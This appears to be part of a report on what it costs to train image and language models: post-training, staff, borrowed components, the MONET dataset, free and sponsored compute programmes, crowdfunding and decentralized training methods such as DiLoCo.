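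Post-training is any further training after the main run. In one common form, reinforcement learning, the model generates images, a program scores them, and training pushes the model towards images that score well. Tuning a model for the GenEval benchmark with one such method, Flow-GRPO, takes about 2,000 A800-hours, according to the owner of its code repository. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* also cites a newer method that reached 95% on GenEval in about 90 H100-hours. At $3 per H100-hour, counting the 2,000 A800-hours as 800 H100-hours, the two would cost $2,400 and $270. A score gained this way overstates the model's general quality.

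A group can also skip the 2,000-hour tuning run, generate 16 images per prompt and use a vision-language model to pick the best. That gives most of the improvement, but each prompt costs 16 times as much, so tuning becomes cheaper after about 267,000 prompts.

### Staff

Cottier and colleagues estimated the development cost of four language models released between 2020 and 2023: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Their estimates of each component's share of that cost are now out of date, and they leave out the cost of acquiring data.

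| Item | Share of development cost | Share without company shares in staff pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Chip rental prices include energy. Owning chips is cheaper over time, since cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average as those that spread the purchase price over the chips' useful life. But owners need the money at the start. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, while the final run used only about $40 million of hardware value and energy.

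Staff probably account for a larger share of a small project's costs, because its computing is cheap. Two people each earning $100,000 a year would cost $100,000 for six months' work, more than 60 times the cost of MicroDiT's final run at $3 an hour. Volunteers work for free, but a project still needs people who can give it months of work.

### Parts and pictures from companies

i1 depends on companies for its autoencoder, text encoder, captions and some of its training images. The captions came from Qwen3-VL, and those images came from OpenAI's GPT-Image, Black Forest Labs' FLUX and Midjourney. MicroDiT used SDXL's autoencoder, a text encoder from Apple, and about 15 million images from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion.

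A group that had to make those 15 million images itself would pay far more than MicroDiT's bill. *Fill the GAP* (2026) puts the cost of images for a 49,000-item dataset at about $3,310 through Google's paid Nano Banana 2 service, just under 7 cents per item. At that price, 15 million images would cost about $1 million. An open-weight generator is cheaper to run. FLUX.1 dev takes 4.7 seconds per image on one GPU, according to *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), so 15 million images would take about 19,500 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $58,000, almost 40 times the cost of MicroDiT's final run.

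Training the components would also be expensive. The extra autoencoder for SeFi-Image took 384 GPU-hours to train, and a general-purpose one would probably take more. A group can avoid the autoencoder by training on pixels. The small CLIP models in *LAION-BVD* took 2,187 A100-hours, or about $2,600 at the common price, and Apple's encoder is much larger than any of them. Qwen3-VL probably cost far more to train than the small image models that rely on it.

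Chandrasegaran and colleagues consider large borrowed networks an unfair advantage on their benchmark because those networks have learned from far more data, and they ask developers to disclose their use. Their own model has no autoencoder, but it still uses a text encoder from Alibaba.

Reused model components and images also come with legal conditions. FLUX.1 dev has a non-commercial licence, which could rule it out for a group that wants anyone to be able to use its model. Images from paid services fall under each provider's terms. GPIC includes only photographs that are in the public domain, have no known restrictions or carry a licence that permits commercial use, and it records whom to credit.

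### MONET

Jasper Research's *MONET* (2026), announced in May, is an image dataset that anyone can download. Its developers work for Jasper, a company that sells AI marketing software. The announcement gives its size as 104.9 million images, while Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, the accompanying paper, give 103.8 million. They started from six public collections of real images and added about 14 million generated ones:

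| Stage | Images left |
|---|---|
| Image and text pairs in the original collections | 2.9 billion |
| After dropping small or unattractive images, adding generated ones and removing duplicates within each source | 121.1 million |
| After safety filters | 118.6 million |
| After removing more duplicates | 111.5 million |
| After removing low-resolution images, stock photos and watermarks | 103.8 million |

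Aubin and colleagues used about 175,000 GPU-hours to prepare the MONET image dataset, running 80 H200s and 60 slower, cheaper L40Ss. Captioning took 79% of that time. If the hours were split evenly among the chips, and an H200 does as much work as an H100 and an L40S a third as much, the total is about 125,000 H100-hours, or $375,000 at $3 an hour. MONET's captioning used roughly 90 times as many GPU-hours per image as GPIC's, partly because MONET used four captioners, three of which wrote long descriptions.

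MONET is free to use, and each image comes with up to five captions and a precomputed latent. Jasper also released a small training program that it says gives good results after about a day on one H200, which would cost $72 at $3 an hour. A 4-billion-parameter model that Aubin and colleagues trained only on MONET scored 74% on GenEval and 85.6 on DPG-Bench, ahead of FLUX.1 dev on both, though it cannot reliably render text in images. A model of the same design did worse when they trained it on the same number of images drawn at random from the original 2.9 billion.

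MONET leaves some preparation costs in place. Its latents work only with the autoencoder from the image model SANA, so a group that prefers FLUX.2's autoencoder must encode the images again. Users must also compute their own text embeddings, and all the captions are in English.

The dataset's legal position is less clear than GPIC's. About 62% of the images come from LAION and COYO, which were collected from the web, and the rights to a web photograph usually remain with its owner. Aubin and colleagues removed 2.4 million images from stock-photo sites and made their synthetic images only with generators under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. But they write that these filters are "not a representation of legal clearance" and leave users to check the terms for their own purposes.

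Generated images cannot fully replace photographs. When Aubin and colleagues trained small models on different mixtures of the two, FID (lower is better) was 8.1 with no generated images, 7.2 with 75% and 15.0 with 100%. MicroDiT's team got good results from generated images alone, but it had a billion of them, from many versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Costs that groups can share

Sehwag and colleagues have a fair argument for leaving out one-off costs. If 100 groups trained on MONET, its $375,000 cost would average $3,750 per group, and none of them would have to pay that share. Published recipes such as i1's spread the cost of experiments in the same way.

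Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier can also learn from the leaders and so spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs. MiniMax's share was larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was about the same as OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether they are right.

Groups still repeat a lot of work. Aubin and colleagues and the i1 team captioned the same collection of Flickr photographs, Megalith, within months of each other. Captions go out of date as captioners improve. Zeng and colleagues found that the choice of captioner makes an important difference to the finished model. Every new model also needs its own storage, testing and staff time.

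A rough budget for a model like MicroDiT starts with $1,500 for the final run at $3 an hour. Multiplying by Cottier and colleagues' median of 2.2, to cover experiments, failed runs, testing and fine-tuning, gives $3,300. Storing a dataset the size of GPIC for three months adds about $770. If no shared dataset has suitable captions, writing new ones for 37 million images adds about $1,700. The total is almost $5,800, nearly four times the cost of the final run, excluding wages.

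## Free research compute, sponsors and donations

A group that gets free computing can avoid most of its training bill. Google gave free TPUs to Marin, an open research project at Stanford, which then trained a language model that would have cost about $2 million on rented H100s. Members of the public have given much less. One crowdfunding campaign for an image model drew pledges of about $56,000 in 2022. Most image models that depend on donations adapt a company's model instead of starting from scratch. Many public programmes that offer free computing accept only people at recognised institutions in particular countries.

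### Converting an allocation to H100-hours

Programmes grant time on many kinds of chip, so their offers are hard to compare until they are in the same unit:

**H100-hours = chips × hours × (chip's rated speed ÷ H100's rated speed)**

The table applies the formula to Google's chips. The H100's speed comes from Marin's *Training on Cloud GPUs*, and most of the other speeds come from Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family* and *TPU v5e*.

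| Google chip | Rated speed (trillion FLOP per second) | H100-hours per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 275 | 0.28 |
| TPU v5e | 197 | 0.20 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 0.46 |
| TPU v6e | 918 | 0.93 |
| TPU7x | 2,307 | 2.33 |

Google's list prices can make a donation of TPU time look larger than it is. A v5p chip-hour lists at $4.20, or about $9 per H100-equivalent hour, which is three times the market rate. The v6e's price is closer to the market rate. heise's *KI-Chips* gives its European on-demand price as $2.97 per chip-hour, or $3.20 per H100-equivalent hour.

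For language models, compute can also be estimated from the number of training tokens (pieces of words). Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. The language model estimates below use this rule and assume that the chips ran at half their rated speed and that an H100-hour costs $3.

### The TPU Research Cloud

Google's TPU Research Cloud is unusually open. *Accelerate your research with the TPU Research Cloud* has a short application form asking for a name, email address, organisation, job title and country. According to the programme's *FAQ*, anyone can apply, and Google sends out invitations on a rolling basis. Successful applicants get a temporary quota of TPUs that they can use within minutes of accepting the invitation.

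In return, participants agree to share their research through papers, open-source code, blog posts or other means. They also agree to give Google detailed feedback and to follow its AI principles. They do not have to release the models they train.

Google's *TPU Research Cloud* describes the programme's hardware as both more than 1,000 TPU devices and "thousands" of chips. The larger description is probably more accurate, because the programme lent Marin a single slice (a connected group) of 1,024 chips.

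Google does not publish a standard size or length for its grants of free TPUs. According to a user's guide on awesomeskills.dev, a quota usually lasts 30 days and works only in one named zone (a group of Google data centres). Part of it may be preemptible, meaning Google can take it back at any time. Thirty days is short for a large run. The final run of i1, the Princeton image model trained mostly on these TPUs, took 29.5 days, not counting the experiments before it.

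The programme helped develop the theory behind today's image generators. In Google's *Researcher Spotlight*, Yang Song, then a doctoral student at Stanford, describes the free TPUs as "absolutely critical" to developing score-based generative models, one of the two main lines of work behind diffusion models. Score-based models contributed to OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

Other users had no university backing. Martin Müller and Florian Laurent, two machine-learning researchers, built a French language model and later scaled up diffusion models on TPU pods. A Canadian grade 10 student and a small team adapted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, to write Python code. EleutherAI, then a volunteer group that met online, had also trained GPT-J on the programme's TPUs.

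Google chose these accounts, so they show who can get in but not how likely an applicant is to succeed.

### What free TPUs still cost

Google charges participants for everything except the TPUs, including storage for the training data and the small virtual machines that control the chips. Google calls these costs "generally minimal", which is fair for a small experiment but less so for multi-terabyte image datasets.

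*Lessons from Two Years of TPU Training in Academia* (Tong and Zheng, 2026) gives a fuller account of storage. The type of disk that Google allows on large v6e machines costs four times as much as an ordinary one. When many machines share a disk, they can only read from it, so a large run cannot save its progress there. Storage buckets are cheaper, but Google also charges for each read and write. Tong and Zheng therefore pack small files into larger ones, which matters for datasets of millions of separate images.

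They also spent thousands of hours on debugging and optimisation. Most research code assumes Nvidia GPUs, while a TPU needs the program compiled in advance for data of a fixed size. If the size changes, the compiler has to run again, which can take minutes. When Tong and Zheng first trained a model on conversations with different numbers of images, the program recompiled for nearly every batch. They added blank images so that every conversation had the same number, and the time per step fell from minutes to milliseconds.

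Some faults gave no warning. For example, a standard function for setting the initial weights should have produced values with a spread of about 0.028, but on TPUs they were sometimes in the billions. Moving a program to TPUs took the pair weeks, and they estimate that rewriting it in Google's framework would have taken months. They still consider the effort worthwhile, because they could not otherwise have trained models such as Cambrian-1 at that scale.

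AI coding tools have removed some of this work. Tong and Zheng found in January 2026 that language models were good at writing scripts to restart interrupted TPUs but often made mistakes in the training code. Newer models may do better.

Billing checks can also keep researchers from using free compute. In *Student researcher blocked*, Rafy, an undergraduate in Bangladesh, had a quota of v5e and v6e TPU chips but could not pass Google's billing check without an international card. Rafy applied for separate Google Cloud credits and faced a wait of four to six weeks. If the TPU quota lasted the usual 30 days, it could have expired before Google decided on the credits.

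Participants do not always get the chips they expect. In *Availability of TPUv3 for TRC participants*, gzhu06 describes repeatedly asking for a large slice of v3 chips and getting a "no capacity" message. In *Cannot use listed and ready TPU from VM for pretraining*, another participant describes joining three times in two years. Earlier, they could easily get five v3-8 slices that Google would not interrupt, but the third time it was hard to get even one, and Google could take it back.

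Small grants can still be useful. A v3-8 TPU slice has four chips and about half the rated speed of one H100, so 30 days on it provides about 360 H100-hours of compute. That is almost three-quarters of the compute used for MicroDiT's final run and 13 times that used for Asuka-FM's.

### Marin

Kilaru and Hall (2025) describe Marin as an "open lab" in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*. The project publishes its models, data, code, experiments and training logs. It is a well-documented example of an academic group training large models on donated hardware, but it builds language models, so its results provide little direct evidence about image models.

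Marin's first model had 8 billion parameters, a size chosen largely because the project had reserved enough capacity to train it for long enough. The run began on 512 v5e chips, with a combined rated speed of about 100 H100s. After 2.7 trillion tokens, the team gained access to a v4 slice with 1,024 chips, equal to about 285 H100s, and tripled the amount of text per step to make better use of the added chips.

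The team began winding down the run at 3.8 trillion tokens, then found that it had more time on the hardware and continued past 12 trillion. The length of the run therefore depended on the hardware allocation as much as on the research.

Marin's 32-billion-parameter run in summer 2025 shows how unreliable spare capacity can be. The run started on 1,024 preemptible v5p chips in four slices. Spare capacity ran short, and the team dropped to three slices after 18,500 steps. At step 21,010, it moved to a reserved v4 slice for the remaining 171,000 steps.

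Each move required technical changes. With three slices, the team had to reduce the batch from 8,192 text sequences to 7,680 so that it divided evenly. The older v4 chips also needed a different way of saving memory.

Besides its hardware problems, the project had sudden jumps in training error that worsened up to step 80,000. Neither limiting the size of each update nor changing the optimizer fixed them. The team solved the problem by adding a normalisation step to the model's attention layers, and it kept the weights it had already trained.

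A later stage also went wrong because test questions from a maths benchmark had got into the training data and a weak shuffling method had put similar documents close together. The team discarded that stage, which had used 1.07 trillion tokens, and ran it again. The discarded work would have cost about $350,000 on rented H100s, an amount that a small group paying for its own computing could hardly afford.

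| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (2021) | 6 billion | 0.4 trillion | 1.4 × 10²² | 8,000 | $24,000 |
| Marin 8B (2025) | 8 billion | over 12 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 340,000 | $1.0 million |
| Marin 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 690,000 | $2.1 million |
| Marin's 2026 run | 129 billion, 16 billion active | about 1 trillion | 10²³ | 56,000 | $170,000 |

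The H100-hour estimates could easily be off by a third in either direction, because they depend on how efficiently the chips ran. Assuming that the chips ran at half speed fits the 32B run, since the v4 slice would then have needed about three months for its share.

The 2026 model is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team published a predicted final training error of 2.252 before the run started, and that the actual error was lower. Reliable forecasts help a group with a fixed allocation because it can test a recipe with little compute and use most of its time on one large run.

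The 32B model was good for its time. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that it beat OLMo 2 32B, the previous best fully open base model, on 32 of 42 tasks, and Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B on 24. On a set of 19 tests, it averaged 65.2%, behind the 68.1% of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, and it was much weaker at mathematics, scoring 15% against 36% on the MATH benchmark.

One full-time engineer kept the run going, with help from a few doctoral students. The team attributes this to the reliability of Google's TPUs, but Google published the post and had an interest in that conclusion.

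Marin now uses H100 GPUs at CoreWeave, a cloud company, as well as TPUs. The two systems do not share storage, so the team has to prepare its TPU data again for GPU jobs. Open Athena, a non-profit that works with Stanford on the project, supplies academic labs with engineers as well as computing. Free chips alone would leave these labs short of engineers.

### Public programmes

The main public programme in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research, started it as a pilot in 2024. It supported over 700 projects in its first two years, on subjects such as protein structure and disease outbreaks, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026).

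Nvidia contributes to NAIRR by giving researchers at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month, a minimum of about 23,000 GPU-hours at eight GPUs per server. If the GPUs are H100s, that time is worth $69,000 at $3 an hour and is slightly more than i1's final run needed.

NSF is now turning the pilot into a permanent service. Jamison (2026), in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*, reports that UC San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will jointly run its operations centre. NSF also announced a $100 million programme for regional AI computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). An equal split would give each hub $10 million, some of which would presumably pay for staff and buildings. NSF intends the hubs for researchers, students and educators.

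Universities also run their own clusters. A single training run for a 32-billion-parameter model used 192 H100s on Stanford's Marlowe cluster, according to Marlowe's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2*. At $3 per chip-hour, that many chips would cost about $13,800 a day.

In Europe, the main provider of free compute is EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating countries that buys supercomputers. By late 2025 it had selected 19 AI Factories, which offer computing, user training and technical help. That year, companies and start-ups could apply for up to 5,000 GPU-hours through Playground, up to 50,000 through Fast Lane, and more through a large-scale option with stricter review. Scientists applied through separate calls. Some of the machines use older chips such as the A100, so 50,000 GPU-hours may equal only about 20,000 H100-hours.

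Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, used public computing to train Apertus, a large language model they released in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The centre's Alps machine has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Training the larger version of Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.5 million H100-hours, or $10.6 million. Like i1, Apertus is fully open.

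The UK's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 GH200s. Counting a GH200 as one H100, training Apertus would occupy the whole machine for almost four weeks. Even a national machine can therefore support very few projects of this size each year, although it could support hundreds of small image models.

India subsidises GPU rental. By 2025, the government's IndiaAI Mission had arranged access to about 38,000 GPUs at an average of 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) per GPU-hour. A group that could rent H100s at that rate would pay about $375 for a training run the size of MicroDiT's.

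The table compares some of these allocations. The EuroHPC rows give the limits in 2025, and the range allows for older and newer chips.

| Allocation | H100-hours | Value at $3 |
|---|---|---|
| One v3-8 TPU slice for 30 days | 360 | $1,100 |
| EuroHPC Playground, maximum | 2,000–5,000 | $6,000–15,000 |
| Nvidia's minimum grant through NAIRR | 23,000 | $69,000 |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane, maximum | 20,000–50,000 | $60,000–150,000 |
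| Marin's v4 slice, for 30 days | 205,000 | $615,000 |

A modest public grant is enough to train most of the low-cost image models of the past two years. Only the largest offers would cover the 314,000 GPU hours used to train Z-Image.

### Company sponsors

Companies have supported open models since before Stable Diffusion. CoreWeave gave EleutherAI the use of 96 A100s to train GPT-NeoX-20B, a 2022 language model. The run took about 1,830 hours, or 176,000 A100-hours, which would be worth $211,000 at this report's common rate.

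Stability AI then became the best-known sponsor. It provided computing for EleutherAI's Pythia language models and helped fund LAION, the German non-profit whose collection of image links supplied the training data for Stable Diffusion. Funding LAION also benefited the company, because Stable Diffusion was its main product.

Stability AI was a risky sponsor. Emad Mostaque resigned as chief executive in March 2024, after reports that the company was short of money. EleutherAI had already reduced its dependence on Stability AI by forming a non-profit in 2023, with support from backers including Hugging Face, the cloud company Lambda and the design company Canva. LAION had also trained some of its models on a public supercomputer in Jülich, Germany.

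A sponsor's withdrawal does the most harm in the middle of a training run, and it does not affect weights and data that a group has already published. A group can limit the damage by saving its progress often and making sure its code can run on more than one kind of chip, as Marin did when its spare TPUs ran out.

The largest recent gift to a non-profit is the $152 million that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle won to build open models for science (Ai2, 2026). Particle News reports that the US National Science Foundation is providing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million in hardware and software, over five years. The first of the new Nvidia systems came online in May 2026 (Ai2, 2026).

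That averages about $30 million a year. At $3 an hour, the whole sum would rent nearly 1,200 H100s all year, though some of it will pay for people and services. Noah Smith, who leads the project, told Nvidia that "we can’t build the models without compute". Nvidia also benefits, since the project's open models and tools will run on its chips.

### Image models paid for by the public

Crowdfunding might raise money for training, but the hosting site can end a campaign before the group receives anything. In December 2022, Unstable Diffusion asked for $25,000 on Kickstarter to build an image model with fewer restrictions on sexual content than Stability AI's. It drew over $56,000 in pledges before Kickstarter shut the campaign down. Kickstarter collects pledges only when a campaign succeeds, so the group received none of the money and had to ask for donations elsewhere.

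The $56,000 was more than MosaicML paid a few months later to retrain Stable Diffusion 2, so a team with the same engineering skill could have trained a similar model from scratch. At $3 an hour, it would now buy almost 19,000 H100-hours, close to the number used in i1's final run. Unstable Diffusion instead planned to adapt Stable Diffusion, and later community projects have mostly made the same choice.

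| Model | Starting point | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Pony Diffusion V6 XL | Stability AI's SDXL | Its developer, PurpleSmartAI |
| Pony V7 | AuraFlow, an open model from the company fal | PurpleSmartAI |
| Illustrious XL | A community model based on SDXL | Onoma AI, a South Korean company |
| Chroma | Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 schnell | Donations and a small sponsor, Fictional.ai |

Chroma went further than ordinary fine-tuning. Its developer, who uses the name Lodestone Rock, cut FLUX.1 schnell from 12 billion parameters to 8.9 billion and trained the result on about 5 million images selected from 20 million. Even so, most of the model's knowledge came from a company's training run.

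Adapting an existing model is a sensible use of a small sum. Developers of these models mainly wanted better anime, illustration or uncensored images, and the original model could already draw most everyday things. Training from scratch would have spent most of the donations on reproducing that ability.

The drawback is that the company's licence and future decisions affect everyone who builds on its work. Chroma's developer could release the model freely because it was built on FLUX.1 schnell, which has an Apache 2.0 licence. FLUX.1 dev's non-commercial licence would not have allowed that. If companies stopped publishing strong weights, donors could still pay to improve the old ones, but those weights would fall further behind the frontier each year.

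### What non-profits could afford

A training run that a volunteer group cannot afford can be a small expense for a large charity. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, spent about $178 million in the year to June 2024. A run as large as Z-Image's whole workflow, at $942,000, would have cost about half a per cent of that, and about 3% of Ai2's yearly average from the NSF and Nvidia award.

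The Blender Foundation, a smaller organisation that develops free 3D software, has an income of a few million euros a year and spends it mainly on developers. It could pay for i1's $63,000 final run without much trouble, but a run on Z-Image's scale would take a large part of its budget and require staff it does not employ.

These comparisons cover only computing costs. Wikimedia would also need researchers, a dataset and a reason to prefer its own image model to an existing open one. A foundation that has the money may reasonably decide that one more image generator would do little for its mission.

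### Who is left out

NAIRR's pilot accepted US researchers and educators from universities, non-profits, public agencies and some small companies with federal grants. A registered American non-profit could apply, but an informal international group could not. EuroHPC's company programme was open only to organisations based in eligible countries, and IndiaAI's subsidies are for users in India. University clusters like Marlowe mainly serve the university's own researchers.

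The TPU Research Cloud is more accessible, since a school student has used it successfully. But the application form requires the name of an organisation, and Google's billing system can exclude people in countries where few students have an international credit card.

Volunteers who aren't eligible for free compute sometimes work with someone who is. BLOOM's international team trained the model on a French public supercomputer because institutions in France could apply for the time. The final run used about 1.08 million A100-hours, worth roughly $1.3 million at the common price of about $1.20 an hour. EleutherAI became a non-profit, which gave it a legal body that could receive grants and employ people.

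Both solutions take time and someone willing to do the paperwork. A group that wants to train a model for a few hundred dollars may find it quicker to rent the chips, but one that needs 20,000 H100-hours has a good reason to find a university partner.

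## Pooling computers over the internet

Volunteers and small companies can train one model together on machines in many places, using ordinary internet connections. By March 2026, such a group had trained a language model with 72 billion parameters. But the largest runs relied on participants with data-centre servers, who in some runs earned cryptocurrency for taking part. Image models of a few billion parameters are small enough to train on one rented server, so pooling computers to train them saves money mainly when volunteers already own their chips.

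### The bandwidth problem

When several GPUs train one model, each works on different examples and produces its own gradient, a list of proposed corrections with one number for every weight. In the standard method the GPUs average their gradients after every step, so all copies of the model stay identical. Inside a data centre the exchange takes a fraction of a second. Over a home connection it takes far longer than the computing, because each machine has to send and receive about one full gradient per step:

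**seconds per step = 2 × parameters × 32 bits ÷ connection speed in bits per second**

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this arithmetic to DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China with 671 billion parameters, at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed. One exchange would take about eight days. Training took about 235,000 steps, so with one exchange per step, communication alone would take about 5,000 years.

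Image models are much smaller, but the standard method is still far too slow for them. MicroDiT has 1.16 billion parameters, so over the internet each exchange would take 21 minutes and its 335,000 training steps would take 13 years. Its developers trained it in 2.6 days on one eight-GPU server.

### Fewer and smaller updates

The main remedy is to let each machine train alone for a while. Google DeepMind researchers published the best-known version, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each round has four steps:

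1. Every machine starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Machine i trains on its own share of the data for H steps without contacting the others, and ends up with weights θᵢ.
3. Each machine works out how far it has moved, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, and the machines average these differences.
4. A second optimizer applies the average to θ, keeping some momentum from earlier rounds. The result is the starting point for the next round.

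With H = 500, the machines communicate once every 500 training steps instead of after every step. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reports that the original DiLoCo tests used models of up to 400 million parameters. It then describes training a model with 1.1 billion parameters on four servers, each with eight H100 GPUs.

The copies of the model diverge between rounds, so averaging them loses some of the progress, and the loss grows with the number of machines. Epoch AI calculates from later tests that splitting training across eight machines instead of one lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, so eight machines do the useful work of about five. If the same pattern held for 10,000 machines, they would need six times as much compute as a central cluster to reach the same result.

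Machines can also send less in each round by rounding the numbers so that each takes fewer bits, which is called quantization. In the run described in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), machines rounded each difference to one of 256 levels, which takes 8 bits instead of 32. They added up the differences at full precision, so the rounding errors did not build up during the addition. Together with 100 local steps per round, this cut communication 400-fold compared with the standard method.

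Sparsification means sending only the most important numbers. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) split the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers, kept the 64 largest in each block and rounded those to 2 bits. Another 12 bits recorded each number's position. A block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each machine kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to its next update, a technique called error feedback. With 30 local steps per round, the total reduction was more than 4,000-fold.

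Sending different parts of the model at different times lets the machines keep computing while they communicate. Epoch AI reports that this technique, combined with local steps and 4-bit numbers, needs about 100 times less bandwidth than the standard method. Google continues to work on the approach. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes its version meant to keep training going when machines fail.

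With 500 local steps and 8-bit numbers, MicroDiT's communication time would shrink from 13 years to about 2.4 days. That is almost as long as the whole run took on one server, and it doesn't include computing time.

### Splitting the model across machines

In DiLoCo, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Training a 10-billion-parameter model in the usual way takes about 160 gigabytes, far more than a gaming card has. Alternatively, each machine can hold a few of the model's layers. One machine runs an example through its layers and passes the result to the machine with the next ones, and corrections travel back along the same route.

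This method, pipeline parallelism, suits large models because of the square-cube law. Doubling a model's width (the number of values that represent each token) doubles the data that machines must pass on but quadruples the computing, so communication takes a smaller share of the time as the model grows. SWARM, a system from 2023, keeps several machines ready for each group of layers and sends work around any that fail. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) reports that SWARM trained a language model with a billion parameters on small data-centre GPUs, with about 20% lower throughput than central training.

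Pluralis, an Australian company that Long founded, has cut the traffic further. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's latest system, which trained the model Pluralis-8B. Each example in that run had 4,096 tokens with 5,120 values each, or 671 megabits at 32 bits per value. Sending that over a 200-megabit-per-second connection would take more than three seconds, while a typical machine in the middle of the pipeline needed less than 0.3 seconds to compute its layers.

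Pluralis solved this by restricting what the layers can write. Every layer's output matrix W has the form

**W = ZUᵀ**

where U is a fixed matrix with 5,120 rows and about 51 columns that all the machines share, and training changes only Z. The layers' output then always lies in the same 51 directions. The sender multiplies by U to get 51 values per token, and the receiver multiplies by Uᵀ to recover the original exactly, apart from some fixed values that both already have. The data shrinks a hundredfold. The price is a less flexible model, since its 8.6 billion trainable parameters stand in for 12 billion in an ordinary design.

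Several machines hold copies of the same layers, and these copies also drift apart. Pluralis averaged 5% of the weights every 20 steps while training continued, so it averaged all of them every 400 steps.

### Machines that fail or cheat

Home and rented machines can go offline at any moment. In the INTELLECT-1 run, each server sent a signal every two seconds, and if one sent nothing for six seconds, the others continued without it. This worked when servers left one at a time, but when four of the 12 failed together, Jaghouar and colleagues had to restart from a saved copy of the model.

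Pluralis had far more turnover, with 669 machines arriving and 607 departing over 40 days. A new machine started with slightly outdated weights, so for its first 400 steps it only received averages from the others, and for the next 100 it trained without its results counting. Pluralis removed any machine that failed in two of three consecutive averaging rounds. In Avraham and colleagues' tests on a smaller model, learning slowed clearly when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each round, then recovered after the faulty ones left.

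An open run also attracts people who want the rewards without doing the work, or who want to spoil the model. Covenant's organisers ran a program that applied each participant's update and measured whether the model's error fell on a small batch of text. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text, which helped catch participants who had copied another's update. Before averaging the updates, the system scaled each one to a typical size so that no participant could dominate. Pluralis instead checked that each new machine was running unmodified software and issued it a signed credential, which the other machines required before connecting.

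### Language models trained this way

Almost all the large pooled runs have produced language models. The table's compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B are estimates based on 6 FLOP per parameter per token, while those for INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are published totals.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Who supplied the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer language model | 2021 | 72.5 million | – | Volunteers with consumer hardware |
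| INTELLECT-1 | Oct–Nov 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 30 companies and individuals, as a donation |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | published March 2026 | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200s, for crypto rewards |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10²² | Pluralis and 176 outside operators |

The 2021 run comes closest to the popular idea of volunteer computing. According to Long, the job took the volunteers 22 days and would have taken more than three months on a server with eight V100s.

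INTELLECT-1 used much more powerful machines. The start-up Prime Intellect organised the run, and the donors included Hugging Face, Arcee AI, SemiAnalysis and people known only by their usernames. They provided up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s, on three continents. Each server trained alone for about 38 minutes and then synchronised with the others. Synchronising typically took under two minutes when all the servers were in the United States. When they were spread around the world, it typically took almost eight minutes, which left 83% of the time for computing.

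The INTELLECT-1 training run would have cost about $135,000 on H100s rented at $3 an hour, judging by its FLOP count and the speed the chips reached. The model scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, between Meta's LLaMA-7B (35.1%) and LLaMA-13B (46.9%), which also trained on a trillion tokens. It scored lower than both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

### Covenant-72B

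Covenant-72B was the largest pooled run to date when Lidin and colleagues described it. Anyone could join, but each participant needed at least eight B200s, which would rent for about $1,500 a day at the November 2026 list price. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI computing. At least 70 took part over the run.

The scores below are percentages on tests without worked examples. K2 is an open model with 65 billion parameters from a conventional cluster.

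| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

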